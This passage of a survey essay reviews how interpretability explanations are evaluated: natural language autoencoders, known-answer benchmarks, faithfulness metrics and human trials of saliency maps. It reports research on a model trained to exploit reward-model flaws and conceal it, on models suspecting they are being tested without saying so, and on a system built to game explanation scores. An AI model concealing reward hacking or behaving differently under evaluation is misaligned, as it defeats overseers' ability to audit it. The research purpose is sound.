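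The two networks could develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while explained variance rose. The final NLAs seem to have mostly avoided this, since paraphrasing their descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points lowered the score only slightly.

Readable descriptions can still be false. Reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, deleting the second doesn't make reconstruction worse. Replacing the second with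 a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not make it worse either, if the new wording doesn't shift the rebuilt activation.

This argument shows that reconstruction doesn't require truth, but the two could still be correlated. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score responds to closeness, and that true claims about a text are the closest on average. This explains the mechanism well, but a measure of closeness can still be a noisy proxy for truth. Their more serious objection is that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the test gives no evidence about claims concerning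 the model's reasoning.

Even for claims about the text, higher reconstruction scores did not bring greater accuracy. Explained variance rose substantially during reinforcement learning, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The descriptions did improve in other ways. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, says they become more informative as reconstruction improves, and performance rose on five tests of whether they reveal known facts about an activation. Some gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA also had the lowest explained variance of the three NLAs but did best on four of the five tests, though differences between the models could easily explain that.

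Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes, distrust specific details and confirm findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld point out that confirmation matters most for a model's hidden aims, where it is also hardest because nobody can observe them directly. Demand for such tools is still growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's newer models can do more reasoning without putting it into words, and that its interpretability team now focuses on present-day safety uses, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't verbalise.

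One such use is detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. For Opus 4.6, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something about the test. But Šekrst and Geld note that the same pattern would appear if the activation represented only artificial-looking text and the model had no belief about being tested.

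An auditing exercise provides a clearer check, because the developers knew the answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with an NLA could trace its behaviour to these flaws without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on documents about the flaws. The verbaliser may sometimes have mentioned them from memory instead of reading them from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the exercise weaker evidence that a description is true of a particular activation.

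Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe only one random baseline for the NLAs' descriptions, in a steering experiment. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This steering produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, so the edited words corresponded to a direction that affects the model's choice.

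Training an NLA on a network with random weights would test the descriptions more directly. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that such a network would still preserve a good deal of information about the input text, so the NLA might reach a fairly high explained variance and describe the text fairly well. But a random network doesn't plan rhymes or suspect that it is being tested, so any description of it doing so would be false. The rate of these false descriptions would give a baseline for the same claims about a trained model. An easier check for the auditing exercise would be to give the verbaliser activations from an unrelated model and count how often it still mentions the reward model's flaws.

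## Tests in which the right explanation is known

In the Claude Haiku 3.5 exercise and in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Other researchers build a right answer into tests of attributions or faithfulness scores. They alter the training data so that a model has to use a certain feature, generate texts from a causal graph they wrote, or edit a model so that one explanation becomes true and another false.

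*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that when a saliency map for a picture of a bird doesn't highlight the bird, the map may be wrong, or the network may be using something else. It is hard to tell which without knowing the right explanation.

### Planting a feature that the model has to use

Adding an obvious cue to the data isn't enough to make the right explanation known. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell dogs from birds in pictures whose backgrounds indicated the animal, and they treated a highlighted background as the right explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on this dataset could also classify the animals from the foreground alone, so a highlighted animal might have been just as correct. They raise a similar objection to Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution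 Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019).

Zhou and colleagues therefore scrambled the labels as well. They kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original picture is right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time on average. At $r = 0.5$, the original picture contains no information about the new label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive. A network that gets 95% of the test images right must be using the watermark, because it would almost never score so well by luck. The absence of a watermark also reveals the label, so in unmarked images they counted a highlight on the watermark's usual place as correct too.

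Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart similar bird species in images altered with watermarks, blur, noise, or changes of brightness or hue. About 70 networks passed 95% accuracy, and for those the researchers expected a correct map to put nearly all of its importance inside the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods, with 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP carries some information about what the network used. It also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with artefacts they can't see.

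For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The models were over 97% accurate, so they must have used these articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. The useful articles received about 12% of the attention and the useless ones about 13%.

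These figures are evidence against using attention to find the important words, but attention may still accurately record one step in the computation. The network processes the text in both directions before it applies attention, so information about an article can reach the neighbouring words, where the network can pick it up.

Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, found the articles almost perfectly in the simple version. In the harder version, the models trained by reinforcement learning missed some useful articles and selected useless ones.

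### Important to the model, unrelated to the label

Zhou and colleagues also argue that attributions should ignore features independent of the label, because relying on such features can only make a model worse. That is true of a white border on randomly chosen images, but not in general.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate patients' fevers. A skin sensor reads $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the signal (the fever) and $d$ is a disturbance from the temperature of the room. A thermometer on the wall reads $x_2 = d$. The room's temperature is independent of who is ill, so $x_2$ alone gives no information about fever. But the best predictor is $x_1 - x_2 = s$, which recovers the fever exactly and gives the two readings weights of equal size. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

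If $s$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1, common ways to measure importance give these results:

| | Skin sensor | Wall thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Correlation with fever | 0.71 | 0 |
| Squared error after replacing the reading with its average | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error after removing the reading and retraining | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared error after retraining on this reading alone | 0.5 | 1 |

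The model's error is 0 with both readings and would be 1 with neither. Removing the wall thermometer makes the model clearly less accurate, but a model with only the wall thermometer does no better than one with neither reading.

An engineer who asks what the model depends on needs to know about the wall thermometer, because the model will fail if the thermometer breaks, but a doctor who wants to learn the signs of fever doesn't need to know about it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the thermometer a nonzero score whenever the room is warmer or colder than average. That score is faithful to the model, even though the reading has zero correlation with the label. Whether the attribution is right therefore depends on which question it is meant to answer.

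The bird experiments may contain suppressors too. A network can tell whether someone has brightened a patch of a photograph by comparing the patch with its surroundings, which are independent of the label. Some of the 31% of importance that SHAP put outside the altered regions could therefore be correct. This argument is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the surroundings, and it doesn't apply to the beer reviews.

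### Texts from a known causal graph

Watermarks and articles are much simpler than the concepts people usually ask about, such as a candidate's age in a hiring model's decisions. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines causal graphs for three tasks: screening CVs, detecting diseases from forum posts, and predicting workplace violence against nurses from interviews. In the CV graph, a candidate's gender affects education and work experience, which affect the candidate's quality. A program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text expressing those values, following a set template and an invented author's persona.

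To find the effect of a concept, the program changes its value, updates everything downstream in the graph, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template, persona and random draws. The reference effect is the change in the explained model's output between the two texts.

Explanation methods score importance on different scales, so Toker and colleagues check the order of the effects. Let $E_{1k}$ and $E_{2k}$ be the reference effects of two concept changes on the probability of class $k$, and let $M_{1k}$ and $M_{2k}$ be the explanation's scores for them. With $K$ classes, the order-faithfulness for one text and one pair of changes is

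$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(E_{1k}-E_{2k})=\operatorname{sign}(M_{1k}-M_{2k})\big]$$

If more education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 and greater age raises it by 0.10, scores of 5 for education and 2 for age are in the right order, while the reverse is wrong. Random scores would get about 0.5 on average.

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. Matching methods look for an existing text that is similar but has the changed concept, and compare the model's outputs on the two texts. The best matching method measured similarity with a network fine-tuned for the same task. Another approach uses a language model to edit the text to change the concept.

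| Method | Single texts, all models | Single texts, DeBERTa | Single texts, GPT-4o | Overall ranking of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned network | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The last column compares each concept's average importance across a dataset. Scores are higher there, as we would expect if some errors on single texts are random and average out. But ranking concepts across a dataset is also a different task from ranking them for a single text, so random error may not be the reason for the higher scores.

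Edits by a language model had scored higher than matching on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews in which people wrote the altered texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit a short review, which may have raised their scores on CEBaB. A researcher who had only CEBaB would have chosen a method that is no better than chance on single texts in LIBERTy.

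LIBERTy's reference answers also reflect a choice to count indirect effects. When the program changes a candidate's gender, the new CV may also describe a different education. A hiring model that ignores gender but uses education will then show an effect of gender. That answer is reasonable for someone studying unequal outcomes, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model reacts to the word "she" needs two CVs that differ only in that word.

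The reference effects also describe the explained model rather than the causal graph, and the two can differ a lot. In the workplace violence data, changing a nurse's race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.72 on average (summed across classes), compared with 0.59 for gender and 0.30 for age. In the graph, the effects on the outcome were 0.48 for race, 1.27 for gender and 1.15 for age. An explanation that ranked race first would therefore be right about GPT-4o, even though race has the smallest of the three effects in the graph.

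### Editing a model to make one explanation false

For explanations written in sentences, researchers can plant a cue in the question, as Hase and Potts did, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) caution in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it omits the cue.

The same two researchers had earlier found a way to test the faithfulness measures themselves. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), they change one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a good measure should score this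 explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer."

Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a measure ranks correctly, with ties counting as half, so random scores get 0.5. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | What it does | Checking facts | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
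| Early answering | Cuts the explanation short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors into the explanation | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The first four measures record how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava also ran a fourth task, on analogies, but call its results unreliable because the edits often failed there.

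Simulatability is at chance everywhere because it almost always gives a tie. Both explanations in the example imply that Rihanna isn't a singer, so both help a reader predict "no" equally well. A related question, such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", could distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' precision score uses such questions, so the result isn't evidence against it. The treatment of ties also changed the paper's conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava's first version counted ties as failures, which gave simulatability a score of 0.013 on facts for Qwen, and concluded that all the measures often fail to beat chance.

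The filler-token measure may not work as well on ordinary explanations. In one variant, Zaman and Srivastava replaced each whole explanation with the same three symbols. The model's confidence without the explanation is then the same for both explanations in a pair, so whichever explanation makes the model more confident gets the higher score. In this test, that is usually the faithful one, because the other contradicts a fact that the researchers put in the prompt. A model's own unfaithful explanations will often be consistent with all the information it has, and they might raise its confidence just as much.

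### Scores that reward the wrong explanation

The edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues tested is another case where the answer is known, because it ignores the network and so can't explain it. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition got the best scores. Both give low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting over them removes little that a classifier needs. When they deleted the most important pixels first, the methods' ranking was roughly reversed.

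The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank the same on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance, never exceeded 0.48, and was at most 0.37 without the edge detector. Averaging over 10,000 images made the mean scores very precise, but the edge detector still ranked near the top. The study shows that such failures can happen, but it covers only one small network, so it can't show how common they are.

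Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can also be badly misleading. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to classify each input as a normal text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale missing. On normal texts, their system runs the original model, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. When it detects that the rationale is missing, it reports zero confidence in the original label, which maximises comprehensiveness.

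| Method, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, altered system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words in the altered system score far higher than LIME's words do for the original model, and the three real methods rank in reverse order. The experiment shows that a developer with an incentive to score well could do so without improving any explanation. It doesn't show that comprehensiveness is useless for ordinary models, because nobody would build such a system by accident. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a set of scores designed to detect explanations that merely encode the label.

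### Removing features and retraining

Hsia and colleagues' trick works because a text with missing words looks unusual. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which avoids this problem. It deletes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. If the explanations found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than random deletion.

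*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is partly an artefact of negative attributions. Suppose a feature adds 1 to a network's raw score for "kite" and 3 to its raw score for "eagle". If both scores start at zero, and considering only these two classes, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 12%. The feature therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite", and ROAR leaves it in the image. But the feature is still evidence that the picture shows one of a few birds, and the new network can learn to recognise kites from it.

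In a test of Integrated Gradients, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of each image. Deleting the features with the largest absolute scores made the retrained network 6% less accurate than deleting features at random, so the method had found important features. They recommend keeping the highest-scoring features and deleting the rest. This gave accuracy over 20% higher than ROAR did, as expected if the kept features matter.

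Retraining has a more basic problem, because it tests what a new model can learn from the data. Suppose two features are identical and the original model uses only the first. Under ROAR, the retrained model would do just as well without the first feature, so an explanation that correctly named it would score poorly. If the top features were kept instead, an explanation that named the second feature, which the original model ignores, would get full marks. The version of retraining from Cai and colleagues that needs the least compute should help, because it retrains only the network's final layer, so the rest of the network can't learn to use a feature it previously ignored.

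### Why the measures might be expected to disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement arises because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains "gorgeous" or "witty", and a review contains both. An explanation that names only "gorgeous" can be read as saying that the word is enough to produce the label, which is true, or that the label depends on the word, which is false. Sufficiency tests the first reading and comprehensiveness tests the second, so the explanation scores well only on sufficiency.

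Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness measures in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. The measures then fall into three groups, which test whether attribution scores predict changes in the output, whether disturbing the named features changes the output, or whether the named features alone preserve it. They conclude that an evaluator should choose a measure according to how people will use the explanation.

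Credit notices show how much can depend on such a choice. The official interpretation of the American rules gives two example methods for finding the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. With this invented scorecard, the two methods give different reasons:

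| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 42 |
| Credit history | 30 | 35 | 38 |

The first method selects income, where the applicant is 10 points short, and the second selects credit history, where the applicant is 8 points short. Either notice could be faithful if the applicant knows which comparison the lender made.

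Shanklin and colleagues are persuasive that some measures test different claims, but they go further and argue that measurement error is not the main reason the measures disagree. Part of their evidence is that each measure can be written out exactly with its own set of choices, but that would also be true of two imperfect measures of the same thing. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores from one deletion test correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77 when they changed the replacement colour, and it's hard to see how that changes the claim being tested. An edge detector's high score also looks like a failure of the measure, since no reasonable use of an explanation requires it to ignore the model.

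### What a zero correlation with "faithfulness" can mean

If a study finds no correlation between plausibility and a faithfulness score, the result applies only to the claim that the score tests. For example, plausible rationales might be no more likely than others to contain words that the prediction depends on, but more likely to contain words that are enough to produce it.

Even for a single claim, the score may be a weak guide to faithfulness. Filler tokens ranked 83% of pairs correctly for Qwen on simple facts and 58.5% for Gemma on multi-step questions. If half of all explanations are faithful, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread for faithful and unfaithful explanations, these diagnosticity figures correspond to correlations with faithfulness of roughly 0.56 and 0.15.

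Suppose that plausibility has a true correlation of 0.3 with faithfulness, and is related to the score only through faithfulness. Its expected correlation with the score is then 0.17 for the better measure, filler tokens on simple facts, and 0.045 for the worse one, filler tokens on multi-step questions. A study would need about 280 explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation, and about 3,900 for the second. Basu and Chakraborty's near-zero correlations each came from 351 to 493 explanations. That would be enough if ICE's win rate were as good a measure as filler tokens on simple facts, but far too few if it were as poor as filler tokens on multi-step questions.

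People preferred short rationales, but long ones scored higher, so rationale length may have hidden the relation. If so, testing more explanations would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading zero.

The result can also depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) measured it by intervening on models' internal activations, and reports that models with alignment training tended to give more faithful and more plausible explanations. This finding compares different models, so faithfulness and plausibility could still have zero correlation among one model's explanations. To interpret a zero correlation, a researcher would first need to test the faithfulness score on pairs with a known answer, using the same model and kind of text.

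## Trials of whether explanations help people

Faithfulness is hard to observe, but an experimenter can easily check whether an explanation helps people do a task better. In a typical trial, one group gets an explanation, another gets a different one or none, and the experimenter counts each group's right answers. Researchers can then check whether automatic scores or people's stated preferences predict who does well.

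### Localisation scores and spotting a classifier's mistakes

Localisation scores compare a saliency map with a box a person has drawn around the object in a photograph. Intersection over union is the area shared by the box and the map's highlighted region, divided by the area they cover together. In weakly supervised localisation, a map is correct if a box drawn around its highlighted region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human box. In the pointing game, a map is correct as long as its highest-scoring point lies inside the human box.

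*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether these scores predict how well people work with a classifier. In the study, 320 laypeople saw images with the label and confidence that ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, had given each one, and decided whether the label was right. Most also saw an explanation, which was a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that makes the classifier most confident), or the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly to the image being judged. A control group got maps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

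About half the participants judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds. Each set had 450 images. The classifier labeled one third correctly and another third incorrectly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to fool it.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
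| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dogs. On ImageNet, the maps hardly changed accuracy, and the similar images helped more. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of trials with saliency maps, also concludes that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than saliency maps did.

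For the 150 correctly classified images in each set, Nguyen and colleagues then correlated the maps' localisation scores with people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. For Grad-CAM on the dog images and extremal perturbation on both sets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

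These correlations are probably too low, because as few as two people judged each image with a given map. If people are right about 80% of the time on average, and the true rate varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, the accuracy of two people has a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.35 would then appear as 0.22. For the other combinations, an observed correlation of zero across 150 images would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.25.

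A more serious problem is that the correlations cover only images that the classifier got right. The correct answer for those images is always "yes", so accuracy is just how often people accept the label. A heatmap that closely matches the object's location may well make people accept the label. But Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the classifier is right, so such a map could also make people accept wrong labels. Even the correlation of 0.22 therefore doesn't show that better-localised maps help people tell right labels from wrong ones.

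### Deletion scores and learning to predict a model

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used this idea to test six attribution methods on image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models' explanations of themselves.

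Each participant studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's answers to seven new images without any maps, and repeated this twice with new images. Hiding the maps during the test prevented participants from simply reading the answer off a map. A method's usefulness is its group's average accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw maps, so 1 means no benefit.

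In the first of three scenarios, a model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a model distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confused, and half of the answers participants saw were wrong.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
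| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues compared how useful explanation methods were to people with the methods' deletion scores, which measure how quickly the model's confidence falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods on images of huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores. The researchers called this alarming because developers often use deletion scores to choose between methods.

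Six methods are too few to support that conclusion. An observed correlation of zero across six methods has a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.81. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of six methods would detect it only about a fifth of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20 methods.

Pooling the three scenarios doesn't help much, because only the husky scenario had large differences between methods. In the fox scenario, no method beat the group without maps, so there was no benefit for the deletion score to predict. In the leaf scenario, the six groups' average accuracies had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With around 30 people answering 21 questions each, chance alone would produce about 1.5 points, so more than half of the variance between methods may be noise.

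If the negative relation is real, it might come from how the maps look. Blacking out scattered pixels can badly disrupt a network, so a speckled map may get a good deletion score and still be hard for a person to read. Colin and colleagues found that simpler maps were more useful on the husky images, with simplicity measured by how well the image file compresses.

They suggest a different reason for the failure on foxes. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered, so highlighting an ear helps little if both species' ears look alike. Across all methods and scenarios, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes. This explanation is plausible, but every method had high similarity on foxes, so the correlation comes partly from comparing just three tasks, which also differ in other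 ways.

### Rankings of three methods

Some trials compare even fewer methods. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), 62 people judged whether faces were happy or angry from only the pixels that an attribution method had scored highest. People did best with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. When the emotion classifier labeled the same masked images, no method was clearly best.

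Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic scores don't represent what helps people. But guided backpropagation produces something like a drawing of the image, so its top pixels may simply have shown people more of the face. If so, people's accuracy measured how recognisable the face was, not how well they understood the classifier. Three methods are also very few for comparing rankings, since two unrelated rankings of three methods are identical one time in six.

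Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, came closer to testing understanding. They gave 166 people maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME and asked them to estimate how accurate a classifier was on each of 12 kinds of object. Estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic scores, including deletion, but Grad-CAM helped people most.

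The results for deletion were different among maps from the same method. For guided backpropagation and LIME, people made better estimates for objects whose maps had better deletion scores. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they also made better estimates when maps scored higher on a version of the pointing game that measures how much of a map's total importance falls inside the box. A score may therefore help find the better maps from one method even if it can't rank the methods. But for several other scores, people made worse estimates when the maps scored better.

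The statistical analysis probably makes these relations look more certain than they are. The scores vary between the 12 kinds of object, but Kares and colleagues allowed for differences between participants and not between objects. Recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this, because there would still be only 12 kinds of object. The classifier's accuracy may also be a confounder. If people tend to guess around 80% whatever they see, their estimates will be best for objects on which the classifier is about 80% accurate, and those objects may also have better maps.

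### Unrelated scores, unsuitable tasks and small comparisons

A correlation may be low because the score is unrelated to what helps people, because the task left explanations little room to help, or because the study compared too few things. The table covers the last two possibilities for the trials above.

| Comparison | Did the maps help people? | Correlated across | 95% interval around an observed zero |
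|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | Little, if at all | 150 images | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | No | 150 images | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | Yes, some much more than others | 6 methods | −0.81 to 0.81 |
| Colin and colleagues, leaves | Yes, by similar amounts | 6 methods | −0.81 to 0.81 |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | No | 6 methods | −0.81 to 0.81 |
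| Kares and colleagues, within one method | Unknown, as everyone saw maps | 12 kinds of object | −0.57 to 0.57 |

The ImageNet task may have been too easy for maps to matter. People often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could recognise objects like teapots without help. The dog breed task was too hard, because highlighting a dog's head doesn't help someone who doesn't know the breed. Only the husky scenario had clear differences in usefulness for a score to predict, and it included just six methods. So none of these comparisons is good evidence that a score is unrelated to usefulness.

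*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by varying the correctness of the explanation directly. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. The AI's answer depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the line had similar bumps, so people needed the explanation, a heatmap, to find the right stretch. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Each participant practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

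| Heatmap's overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness therefore affects what people can do with an explanation, at least when they have no other information. Even perfect heatmaps helped only some participants, while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

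Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold, because accuracy fell clearly between 85% and 70% overlap but not between 70% and 55%. They could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more. But people with 70% overlap were already only 4.4 points above chance, so accuracy could hardly have fallen that far unless the heatmaps had misled them. Accuracy may have levelled off only because people were already guessing.

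The group averages imply a correlation between overlap and accuracy of about 0.35 across all 200 participants, but only about 0.07 among those whose explanations had 70% or 55% overlap. A study that compared only fairly poor explanations could therefore find almost no relation, even though correctness matters. Baer and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier correlation studies, which often compared explanation methods with similar automatic scores.

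This trial doesn't show that deletion or any other automatic score works. The researchers knew exactly which stretch mattered and set the overlap themselves, whereas a deletion score estimates how correct an explanation is for a real network.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than testing what they can do with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches using a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates.

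In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people made the decision about the food themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanations. Each person who got explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, when deciding about the food | 37% | 63% |
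| Accuracy about the food, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy about the food, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results on the prediction task did not indicate that ingredient lists would leave people more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. Preferences also reversed between the tasks, and people who made real decisions preferred the explanation that protected them less. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanations to predict what the AI will do, but can make a decision with less effort by following its recommendation.

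Whether the preference was a mistake depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy about the food was similar for the two kinds of explanation. If we take the table's figures at face value, people decide better with similar plates when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time, and with ingredient lists when it is right more often. But the difference when the AI was right could easily be due to chance, and in many settings catching the AI's errors is the main reason to involve a person.

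The comparison covered only two kinds of explanation, so it shows that people can prefer the less helpful one, but not how often they do. In the trial by Kares and colleagues, people made better estimates with Grad-CAM, but preference would not have helped anyone choose it. Average satisfaction with the three kinds of map differed by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

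### Predicting people's ratings

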